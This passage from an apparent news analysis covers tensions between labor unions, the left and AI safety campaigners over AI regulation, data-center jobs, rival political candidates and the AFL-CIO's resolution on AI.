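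The executives have an obvious interest in such rules. But that interest doesn't explain why Hinton gives the same warning after leaving Google, or why many of the industry's critics agree with him. The disagreement is about what would change if someone else owned the companies. If workers owned them, the savings from automation could pay for shorter hours, and much of what Fain and Workers Vanguard object to would disappear. But a system that nobody could control would be just as dangerous under worker ownership.

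The left can reply, with good reason, that ownership affects how people build AI. Companies and governments racing each other for profit or military advantage have less patience for safety tests. Safety advocates make the same complaint about competition, and they usually propose a treaty or a regulator. Workers Vanguard expects little from either, because it thinks the American government wants to win the race.

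Talk of extinction can put off the people it is meant to recruit. When Understanding AI asked about Sanders's comments on existential risk, Merchant said they were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI threatens human existence, had the opposite complaint. He went to the London march that PauseAI ran with Pull the Plug and disliked its "generic lefty anti-big-tech" tone. He still wanted groups with deep disagreements to work together on common interests, but felt the other side had not done its part.

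The two camps have also backed rival candidates. In a March 2026 primary in North Carolina, a super PAC led by Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the candidate Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

### Divided members and different aims

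Unions would disagree about data centers even without AI safety organizations. Slaiman and Turner both want to protect their members' jobs, and they disagree because building AI helps one group and using it threatens the other. The AFL-CIO faced a similar split over climate change, which set coal miners and construction workers against other unions. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that the federation eventually found a way to handle that split, but that this time "the actual technology is the threat."

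Money can at least partly settle this kind of conflict. The Sanders bill promises union jobs at later data centers, but those jobs depend on future laws and wouldn't support a laid-off electrician in the meantime. Guaranteeing work on power lines, power plants and public buildings before a halt began would address more of the trades' objection. The AFL-CIO already wants much of that work for its own sake. The deals with AI companies involve partly the same conflict, since they benefit members who do construction for the industry or license their voices to it, but may hurt others.

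More money would not settle whether to negotiate terms for AI or halt it, or resolve the doubts about superintelligence. Even if the electricians and the office workers agreed on everything, they would probably ask for bargaining rights, safety rules and a share of the gains, all of which assume that new AI systems will keep coming. ControlAI would regret it if employers used weaker systems to lay off millions of people, but its campaign would still succeed if it got the ban it wants.

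Nelson is closer to the safety advocates than most union leaders are, and she thinks the AFL-CIO resolution fell short. She wants every union in one room to discuss how AI affects its members. But she would ask them "how are we going to build this from the ground up" so that it centers on people, while safety advocates who want a ban ask whether anyone should build it at all. The AFL-CIO resolution says workers should decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI, but its specific demands are all about how.
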